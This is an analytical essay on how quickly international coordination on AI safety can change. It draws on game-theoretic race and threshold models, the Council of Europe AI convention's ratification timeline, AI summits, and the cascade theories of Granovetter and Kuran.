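# How fast international coordination on AI safety can shift, and what makes rapid change possible

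## The collective action problem in AI risk and how its speed of change is measured

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by states, companies and researchers to agree on limits to dangerous AI development and keep to them. They worry about dangers ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks and new pathogens to machines that escape human control. Many of these actors would prefer that everyone took more care, but few want to be the only one doing so. That makes AI safety a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the effort to others.

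Whether such a situation can change quickly depends a good deal on what counts as a change. Governments have produced joint declarations on AI within months, but the first treaty on AI, whose preparation began in 2019, was still not binding on anyone in October 2026.

### Who pays for restraint and who benefits

Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are examples. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company that takes safety measures bears the cost itself, but the reduction in risk benefits its competitors and every country. Markets therefore tend to supply too little safety. Nations, companies and research institutions can each become free riders, benefiting from others'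 restraint without restraining themselves.

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. Each adopter loses 3 units of value but lowers the common risk by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten adopt the measure, each gains 10 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If one drops out while the other nine continue, it gains 9 and loses nothing. If only one adopts the measure, it gains 1 and loses 3, for a net loss of 2. Each developer is therefore 2 units better off not adopting, whatever the others do, and if everyone reasons this way, all ten end at zero. This problem arises whenever a developer loses more by adopting a measure than it gains from its own adoption, but less than all the developers together gain from it.

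Real actors differ in size, which can make the problem easier to solve. If one of the ten developers had so much at stake that the measure was worth 4 units to it, that developer would give up the 3 units alone and the others would free ride. The economist Mancur Olson, in his classic 1965 account of the problem, called actors in this position a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might fit the description, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that great powers acting separately may drive each other to race harder.

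The example also has the weakness of assuming that contributions add up. Safety research roughly does, since a published method helps everyone who reads it. Some safety work also advances capabilities, though, which gives a government a security reason to keep it secret. Restraint may not add up, because if nine developers decline to train a dangerous system and the tenth trains it anyway, the nine may have held back for very little benefit.

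### States, developers and researchers

Coordination between states means accepting common rules and, in its more demanding form, verification, which lets parties check that others keep an agreement. The London policy institute Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China currently wants this. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements because it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The claim about the United States seems too strong, because an agreement could restrain Chinese developers and American law cannot. A collective action problem keeps states from obtaining this benefit. Many other countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and fear of losing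 access to it has made them less willing to support strict rules.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They coordinate when they test, disclose or delay on the same terms as their competitors. Chatham House points out that competition rewards secrecy and speed, and that governments are poorly equipped to counter this: when Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

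Researchers can coordinate on evidence, as in the International AI Safety Report, which the British government backs, and on research priorities, as in the Singapore Consensus. They can also make public appeals, such as the early 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They cannot sign treaties and usually cannot stop a product launch, but their agreement matters to the other two groups because states that disagree about the basic size of a risk have little to negotiate about.

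### A ladder of agreement

One can rank AI agreements on five levels by how much they require of those who join. The lowest level is a shared statement, which requires only agreement on wording. The first major United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States introduced and 193 nations supported, belongs here. So does a recent European Parliament resolution that calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It passed by 405 votes to 133, but it only states support for a treaty and is still far from being one itself.

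The rung above a shared statement is a communication channel, which is regular or emergency contact between governments, such as the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva under President Biden. Next is a voluntary commitment, such as the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, in which an actor promises particular conduct but faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise. A binding treaty goes further by creating legal duties. The top rung is verified compliance, which adds a way to check whether the parties perform those duties, and no international agreement on AI has reached it.

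Coordination can move quickly on one rung and not at all on the next. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, set up its Hiroshima AI Process after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By 30 October 2023, eleven months after that release, the G7 had adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, with provisions on testing for biological threats and on models that copy themselves. That is fast for seven governments, but the code remained voluntary. Movement on the lower rungs is also easy to reverse. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued at their 2025 summit does not contain the word "safety".

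### Four clocks and one treaty

A formal agreement passes through four stages that can be timed separately: from warning to talks, from talks to signature, from signature to entry into force (the date from which a treaty legally binds its parties), and from entry into force to changed behaviour. Separating them helps because different people control each one. Campaigners and officials can bring about talks, but ratification usually lies with national governments and parliaments, and any change in behaviour happens inside agencies and companies. A voluntary code needs no ratification, which is one reason the G7 could be so quick.

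The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, is the natural case for testing these measures of speed. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union.

| Clock | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to talks | October 2020: the Council's Parliamentary Assembly calls for a binding instrument | April 2022: the negotiating committee begins its meetings | 18 months |
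| Talks to signature | April 2022 | 5 September 2024: the first parties sign in Vilnius | 29 months |
| Signature to entry into force | 5 September 2024 | Not reached by October 2026 | More than 25 months so far |
| Entry into force to changed behaviour | Not started | | |

The start of the first clock is debatable. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, her report for the Parliamentary Assembly, describes the resolutions of October 2020 as the Assembly's call for a treaty. But according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024), an earlier committee was asked in 2019 to examine the feasibility of such an instrument. Talks began more than two years after that. Any clock that starts with a warning has a debatable starting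 date, because there is nearly always an earlier warning.

The negotiators took ten meetings over 23 months to finish the text, having started before ChatGPT was released. They submitted the draft on 15 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, adopted it just two months later, on 17 May. But Ævarsdóttir, who attended several of the plenary sessions, complains that in the rush to finish, a closed drafting group settled some of the final compromises, above all on the treaty's scope, too late for the full committee to debate them meaningfully.

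The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, according to its official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024). This is a minimum-participation clause, which makes a treaty binding only once a stated number or share of parties has joined, and the number here is small. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By October 2026, the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. Any of the fifteen member states that had signed could supply one.

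The European Union took twenty months to move from signature to ratification, even though the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Strong opposition therefore does not seem to explain the delay, at least in this case, the only one completed so far.

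Changes in behaviour will be harder to date than any of this. Each party must submit its first report within two years of joining. The conference of the parties meets only if a majority of them or the Committee of Ministers requests it, and each party's own authorities supervise compliance. The treaty also lets parties "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government whose existing laws already suffice need not do anything new. The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its 2024 AI Act, so if European companies behave differently in 2028, the change may have little to do with the treaty.

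The convention also does not bind companies in the same way as public authorities. Each party decides how to deal with the private sector and states its choice in a declaration. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors in full, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir calls the arrangement a significant loophole, since private firms develop and deploy many AI systems. Her objection is directly relevant to AI risk, where the conduct of a few companies matters most.

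A treaty that really restrained frontier developers could take longer than the Council of Europe convention, which has produced no binding obligation in six years. It would affect much larger interests and would have to include China, which took no part in the convention's negotiations. But it could also move faster, because the convention's progress may have been slow due to its modest demands, which gave no government anything urgent to gain from ratifying it. One treaty is too little evidence to tell which is more likely.

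### Where coordination stands

While the convention moved through its stages, governments met at a series of AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the participating countries issued the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul summit of 2024 kept the emphasis on safety. Britain and the United States founded public institutes to study the safety of AI models, other countries followed, and in autumn 2024 the American government announced an international network of these institutes. Several of them still test for AI threats together.

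The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with twelve-figure investment announcements, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive. India hosted the fourth summit, in 2026.

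Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the turn towards competitiveness to the Trump administration. In late 2023, a year before the American election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. By then, the French start-up Mistral had become a company worth protecting. Rivalry with China and industry lobbying also contributed to the turn. This matters for any forecast of how quickly the mood could swing back, because a change of government in Washington would remove only one of the causes. However, much of the evidence for the turn concerns names and wording, and Kraus lists work that continued despite it, including new state laws in the United States and the first AI dialogue between Britain and China.

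The United Nations has added two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Chatham House expects limited results from them. The UN cannot override sovereign states on technology, and it usually decides by consensus, so its texts tend towards what the least willing member will accept. Chatham House also thinks a durable system of governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction clearly does governments more political harm than coordinating would.

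The European Union's ratification in May 2026, more than a year after Paris, does not fit easily with a simple story of retreat. European leaders have not chosen between the two aims either. In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign access to the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks, which alarmed governments that rely on them. *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the agenda for the leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November put competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" first and international cooperation on AI governance after them.

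## When restraint becomes each actor's best choice

In the earlier example of ten developers, each did better by skipping the safety measure, however many others adopted it. A growing coalition only increased the benefits of free riding for those outside it. In other collective action problems, restraint becomes each actor's best choice once enough others adopt it. These problems can remain unsolved for years and then resolve quickly.

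Game theorists treat the two situations as different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium (a state in which no actor gains by changing its behaviour alone) is therefore the one where nobody cooperates. In a coordination game, an actor does better by cooperating if enough others do. Such a game has several equilibria, and a group can stay in a bad one simply because each member expects the others to.

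### Turning one game into the other

Suppose ten actors can each either race or restrain themselves. An actor that restrains itself loses 4 points and gives 1 point to everyone, itself included. If k others restrain themselves, an actor that joins them gains k + 1 and loses 4, for a net of k − 3, while an actor that races gets k. Racing is better by 3 at every value of k, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. All ten race and get 0, although they would get 6 each if they all restrained themselves.

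If each restrainer also reduces every racer's payoff by 0.5, for instance by refusing to trade with that racer or sell it computer chips, racing yields k − 0.5k, or k/2. Restraint is then the better choice when k − 3 is greater than k/2, which means k must exceed 6.

| Others restraining (k) | Restraint | Racing, no penalty | Racing, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
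| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |

No restraint and universal restraint are now both equilibria. The tipping point between them is the number of restrained actors beyond which the rest do better by joining. If six actors show restraint, each sees only five others doing so and does better by leaving, so the coalition falls apart. If seven do, each remaining racer gains by joining, even though an observer counting the restrained actors would see almost no difference between the two groups.

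The example makes penalties look easier than they are, because it assumes that restrainers lose nothing by imposing them. If each restrainer instead lost 0.25 for every racer it refused to deal with, restraint would be the better choice only once k exceeded 7, and the first actor to restrain itself would lose 5.25 instead of 3. Penalties of this kind help a large coalition a lot but leave a small one worse off. They also work only against a target that depends on the coalition. A country that makes its own chips, for example, would not lose much from a chip embargo.

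The economist Thomas Schelling compared the payoffs from cooperating and not cooperating for every possible number of cooperators. In his best-known example, recounted in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), ice hockey players leave their helmets off because doing so gives them a slight competitive edge, although all of them would be safer if everyone wore one. If the edge persists however many opponents wear helmets, persuading a few players to start will not lead the rest to follow, and the league has to make a rule.

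States have no higher authority to enforce restraint, so the economist Scott Barrett looks for treaties that change the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, describe two designs. One is to restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. This works if countries would lose more from the trade restrictions than they would gain from free riding, and if each is confident that others will join. The other is to adopt a technical standard that becomes more valuable to each country as more countries use it, which is how the MARPOL treaty limited the oil that tankers release into the sea. A shared safety test for AI models could work the same way if large markets admitted only models that had passed it.

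### Signing without going first

Even with the penalties in place, the first actor to restrain itself loses 3. A minimum-participation clause, like the one in the Council of Europe convention, removes that risk.

Suppose the treaty requires members to restrain themselves and penalize racers only after eight of the ten actors have joined. An actor that signs when fewer than seven others do loses nothing, because the treaty never takes effect. If exactly seven others sign, the actor's signature brings the treaty into force, and the actor gets 4 instead of 0. If eight others sign, joining yields 5 and staying out yields 4. If all nine others sign, joining yields 6 and staying out yields 4.5. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and is sometimes much better.

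But the threshold has to be set correctly. With a threshold of five, the first five members would get 1 each and would stay, because the treaty would end if any of them left. But a sixth actor would get 2 by joining and 2.5 by staying out, so the treaty could stall at five members. A threshold of ten would let any single actor block the whole agreement. A threshold of eight is above the tipping point and still lets the treaty take effect if two actors refuse to join.

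The clause also depends on the penalties. Without them, a treaty of eight would give its members 4 each and the two outsiders 8 each. Every actor would then want to be an outsider, and several might wait to see who else signs. Even the full design can fail. If nobody expects anyone else to sign, signing brings no gain, and governments may not bother. This problem is much easier to solve than the original one because only expectations have to change.

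Real actors are also unequal. If an AI treaty took effect once a set number of countries had joined, it could do so without the United States or China. Its members would then accept the disadvantages of restraint while the two leading countries kept racing. Drafters could avoid this by naming the countries that must join, or by requiring that members together hold a certain share of the world's advanced computing power.

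### Ostrom's conditions and the trouble with scaling them

Some groups sustain restraint without any treaty. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource that overuse would destroy, such as a pasture or a fishery. Dasdan summarises her 1990 book's conditions for success as small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor, and sanctions that start mild and become harsher for repeat offenders. He adds that many shared resources lack these conditions.

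Group size carries over to AI fairly well, because only a few companies in a few countries train the most capable models. The group's boundaries are less secure, and its membership may change. Dasdan points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which joined the leading developers in early 2025 with far less computing power than its rivals had needed. Monitoring is harder still, because a government cannot easily see what runs inside a foreign data centre, whereas fishermen can see each other's boats.

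The sanctions seem the hardest part to transfer, and the lack of an authority above states is only part of the reason. A mild first penalty makes sense if the community can survive the first offence and the offender can learn from it. That may be true when a company skips a safety test. But if the feared offence is training a system that escapes human control, the community could fail to survive the first breach, so states would have to deter it with a heavy penalty agreed in advance.

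### Races in which the winner can lose too

Most AI developers and governments expect to gain something by being first, an incentive missing from the examples so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race with this incentive. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

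Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en; otherwise the teams choose full safety.

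With µ and e both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. In this model, merging projects or reducing hostility can make a dangerous race safe without any agreement on safety.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners. For two teams at maximum enmity with µ set to 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

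The model is limited by its assumption that teams at maximum enmity regard a disaster as no worse than a rival's success. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption. They let two states choose between pausing, which they treat as perfectly safe, and racing towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant fields), with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racer wins. The crucial variable is C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

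For two evenly matched states, with low uncertainty about the technology and no prize for the loser, the formulas give thresholds for C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, which makes the situation a coordination game. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other does not. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

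An uneven race can also go wrong because only one state pauses. If one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the follower sees taking risks as its only chance to win.

These figures deserve some caution. They depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues infer from surveys of AI researchers. In their model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also concludes that the race is a coordination game. It assigns payoffs of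 5 to each side under mutual restraint, 3 to a lone racer and 0 to the rival that held back. But Dung also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Roussel, so the two papers are not independent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze this in more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety work advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (going no faster than safety work allows) are both equilibria, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

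The risk from racing has to be surprisingly large before two firms gain by holding back together. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both moved no faster than safety work allowed. Holding back makes the pair better off only if racing brings a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 10% a year. The threshold is this high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would hold back at a lower level of risk.

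Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their older model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so visibility deters cheating. AI developers do adjust as they go, which favours transparency, but a final sprint towards a decisive system might look more like the single choice in the older model.

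### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the ten-actor example, the restrainers imposed the penalties. A looming catastrophe could also serve as the penalty. If countries know exactly how much restraint will avert it, and each country's share is necessary, then a country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

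Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

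When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine of ten groups faced certain catastrophe and the tenth faced a 93% chance of it. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77, even though the students proposed higher targets than before. With a known threshold, 98% of them contributed at least what they had pledged, whereas 82% contributed less than their pledge when the threshold was uncertain.

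Coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain because an extra expensive chip costs its buyer more than it returns. If nine players each buy 15 chips towards a known threshold of 150, the tenth can complete the total for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together would gain €2 from it, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which no player has an incentive to buy a chip that would benefit the group.

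In a second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which this happens. They calculated that cooperation could hold only if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than 15.8 chips. This is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, the price of an expensive chip minus the buyer's own return from it. They report results for 500 students and five ranges.

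| Possible thresholds | Groups that made catastrophe impossible | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the range from 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the range from 140 to 160, every group suffered catastrophe. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures so closely that the two papers probably report the same groups for those conditions, which would make the second paper a weaker replication than it appears. But the sharp change between the two middle ranges is new evidence, and it occurs where the theory predicts.

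For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability, or of carelessness, at which control fails. Experts dispute where it lies and whether it exists. On this evidence, uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be may do little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about where the danger begins could prevent it. Better tests for dangerous capabilities could narrow the range of possible thresholds, but a partial improvement might change nothing. The groups that faced a range of 20 chips still failed, though they knew the threshold far more precisely than those that faced a range of 100. Tests could therefore improve for years without visibly affecting governments, and governments could then start cooperating quite suddenly.

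Under the formula, a larger feared loss can also make cooperation an equilibrium. With the widest range, this would happen if each player stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15. Someone who thinks the loss would be human extinction may find restraint worthwhile even with a very vague threshold. Most governments do not seem to think in those terms, and the experiments did not test stakes of that relative size.

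AI also differs from the experiment because the students knew that a threshold existed and knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies in which players did not know the odds. In some, groups did worse than with known odds, and in others the difference was not significant. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. Even imprecise warnings about AI catastrophe may therefore help somewhat.

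The students' contributions were also added together, whereas a single developer could cross an AI threshold alone. If everyone knew where that threshold was, this difference would favor restraint, because no developer could cross it and count on the others' restraint for protection. If nobody knows, each developer can reason like the student who declines to buy one more chip, since another step brings a definite commercial gain and a small, shared risk.

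### Whether AI is harder than arms control

Dasdan argues that AI is a harder coordination problem than any the world has managed so far. He describes a group as trapped in a race when five conditions hold: there are several independent actors; each chooses between restraint and advantage, and its choice affects the others; seeking advantage is each actor's best choice whatever the others do; all would still prefer universal restraint to a universal race; and no one can effectively enforce an agreement. He proves that such a group ends up in a universal race and stays there, and that removing any one condition breaks the trap.

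The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost by definition, because the third and fourth conditions already describe a prisoner's dilemma and the fifth rules out the usual remedies. The more important claim is that AI meets the conditions, which Dasdan supports by comparing AI with weapons that states have managed to limit.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
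|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by enrichment level | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
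| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Military only | Both |

The points about dual use and economic value are persuasive. A government that gives up nerve gas loses little else, but one that gives up advanced AI may also lose economic growth. Other entries are less convincing. Dasdan calls the barriers to entry low but puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. He counts biological weapons as observable but later cites researchers who blame verification failures for leaving the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective. He also concedes that governments could track the specialised hardware that large models need, although he expects more efficient training to erode this advantage.

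Dasdan also combines the conditions into a "Tragedy Index" by rating each from low (10) to extreme (10,000) and taking the geometric mean. Transformative AI scores 3,981, climate change and nuclear rivalry score 1,000 each, and hockey helmets score 16. AI's score is about four times that of the other severe cases, though he describes the gap as "orders of magnitude". The ratings are his own judgements, and changing AI's three extreme ratings to high would bring its score level with climate change.

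The third condition, that racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, matters most, and Dasdan's own reasoning undermines it. He argues that everyone would prefer universal restraint because the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, making the expected value of winning negative even for the winner. But if winning is that bad, an actor whose rivals have all stopped should stop too. Racing would then not always be the best choice, and AI development would be a coordination game of the kind that Roussel and colleagues describe.

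Both claims could hold if a lone racer is much safer than two competing ones because it can take its time. Each actor would then want to race alone, even though racing together would be disastrous, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Many developers may well see their position this way. One could also argue, as Dasdan does in a caveat, that decision-makers discount the catastrophic risk. He thinks they would still be trapped in a wasteful race, though a less severe one. Either way, whether restraint is each actor's best choice depends on what the leading actors believe about the danger of winning, and beliefs can change faster than technology or geography.

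His supporting cases have a similar weakness. He lists bank runs among the traps that meet all five conditions, but a depositor gains from withdrawing only if others might withdraw too. A bank run is therefore a coordination game, and deposit insurance largely solved it. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. That case is a poor guide to what rivals can agree on in peacetime, because the two sides were already at war.

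Dasdan presents the work as preliminary and names observations that would refute him, such as a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major AI developers. The lack of such a pause does not prove him right, because actors stuck in the bad equilibrium of a coordination game would also race. Actors in the two games would behave differently only if they had good reason to believe that their rivals were holding back, and no leading AI developer or government has yet been in that position for long.

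## How a few early movers can bring along the rest

In the ten-actor example with penalties, restraint became worthwhile for every actor at the same point, once seven others had adopted it, so nobody had a reason to go first. Real governments and companies differ in how much they worry about AI and how much they would lose by holding back. If one is willing to act alone, and its example is enough to get another to follow, the group may pass its tipping point without a treaty.

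### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices whose costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others make the same choice. His running example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes and the spread of inventions too. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must join before that person will. Thresholds range from 0% for an instigator to 100% for someone who would never riot.

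Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, everyone with a threshold of r or less will riot at the next step, so the next share is F(r). The riot stops growing when r = F(r), because everyone who would join a riot of that size has already done so. A riot that starts from nothing stops growing at the lowest such r.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 other rioters to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting first.

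| People rioting now | Rioting at the next step, original crowd | Rioting at the next step, changed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

If a second person in the changed crowd started rioting for any reason, such as a quarrel with a policeman, the other 98 would follow. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

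The same sensitivity appears with a more realistic spread of thresholds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds spread) is 12, the formula gives about four rioters. If it is 13, nearly all 100 riot. The jump comes at about 12.2. A wider spread gives more people thresholds near zero, and above 12.2 there are enough of them for each group that joins to draw in the next. Because the average stays the same, a survey that reported only average willingness would not show the difference.

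Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So just over half will produce one rioter or none, even though the city's overall mix of thresholds would support a general riot. Two crowds from the same city can therefore behave in opposite ways even if nobody's threshold has changed.

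AI coordination is hard to forecast. It depends mostly on a small number of companies and governments, so it can stall if no remaining actor is willing to move next, and an outsider can rarely tell what a government would do if three others had already acted. But a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the next one will fail, because one election might produce a government that is willing to move.

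Actors also pay more attention to some peers than to others. Granovetter gives the example of a person who has a threshold of 50% and counts friends double. This person would normally stay out of a riot that 48 of 100 people in a crowd have joined. But if 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Allied governments probably influence each other in a similar way. Friendships can also hold a cascade back. When Granovetter's team added them to simulations of the original crowd, the most common result was a single rioter, presumably because the next person in line was watching friends who had not yet joined.

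### Why sudden change surprises the people who bring it about

Granovetter assumes that everyone can see how many others have joined. Where dissent is dangerous, people hide which side they are on, so nobody knows how close the crowd is to moving. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one doesn't hold because of social or political pressure.

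Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumes that people weigh reputation and integrity when they choose a side in public. Reputation matters because a side with more supporters can offer its members more, and integrity matters because people dislike misrepresenting what they think. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny.

In a simple version of his model, a person's private position x runs from 0 (entirely with the government) to 1 (entirely with the opposition), and S is the share of the public that openly opposes the government. The reputational reward for joining a side equals that side's share of the public, and the reward for honesty equals 1 minus the distance between the person's public and private positions. Opposing the government then yields S + x, and supporting it yields (1 − S) + (1 − x). A person does better by opposing it when S is greater than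 1 − x. The person's threshold is therefore 1 − x, so the people who dislike the government most turn against it first.

Now suppose that everyone's private position is 0.9. If nobody opposes the government openly, opposition yields 0.9 and support yields 1.1, so everyone supports a government they detest, and an observer would see unanimous support. Once more than 10% oppose it openly, all the others do better by joining them.

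Kuran gives examples of revolutions that surprised people who were well placed to foresee them. Early in 1917, Lenin told listeners in Switzerland that people of his age would not live to see revolution in Russia, and the tsar fell within months. In September 1977, a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, but he left the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

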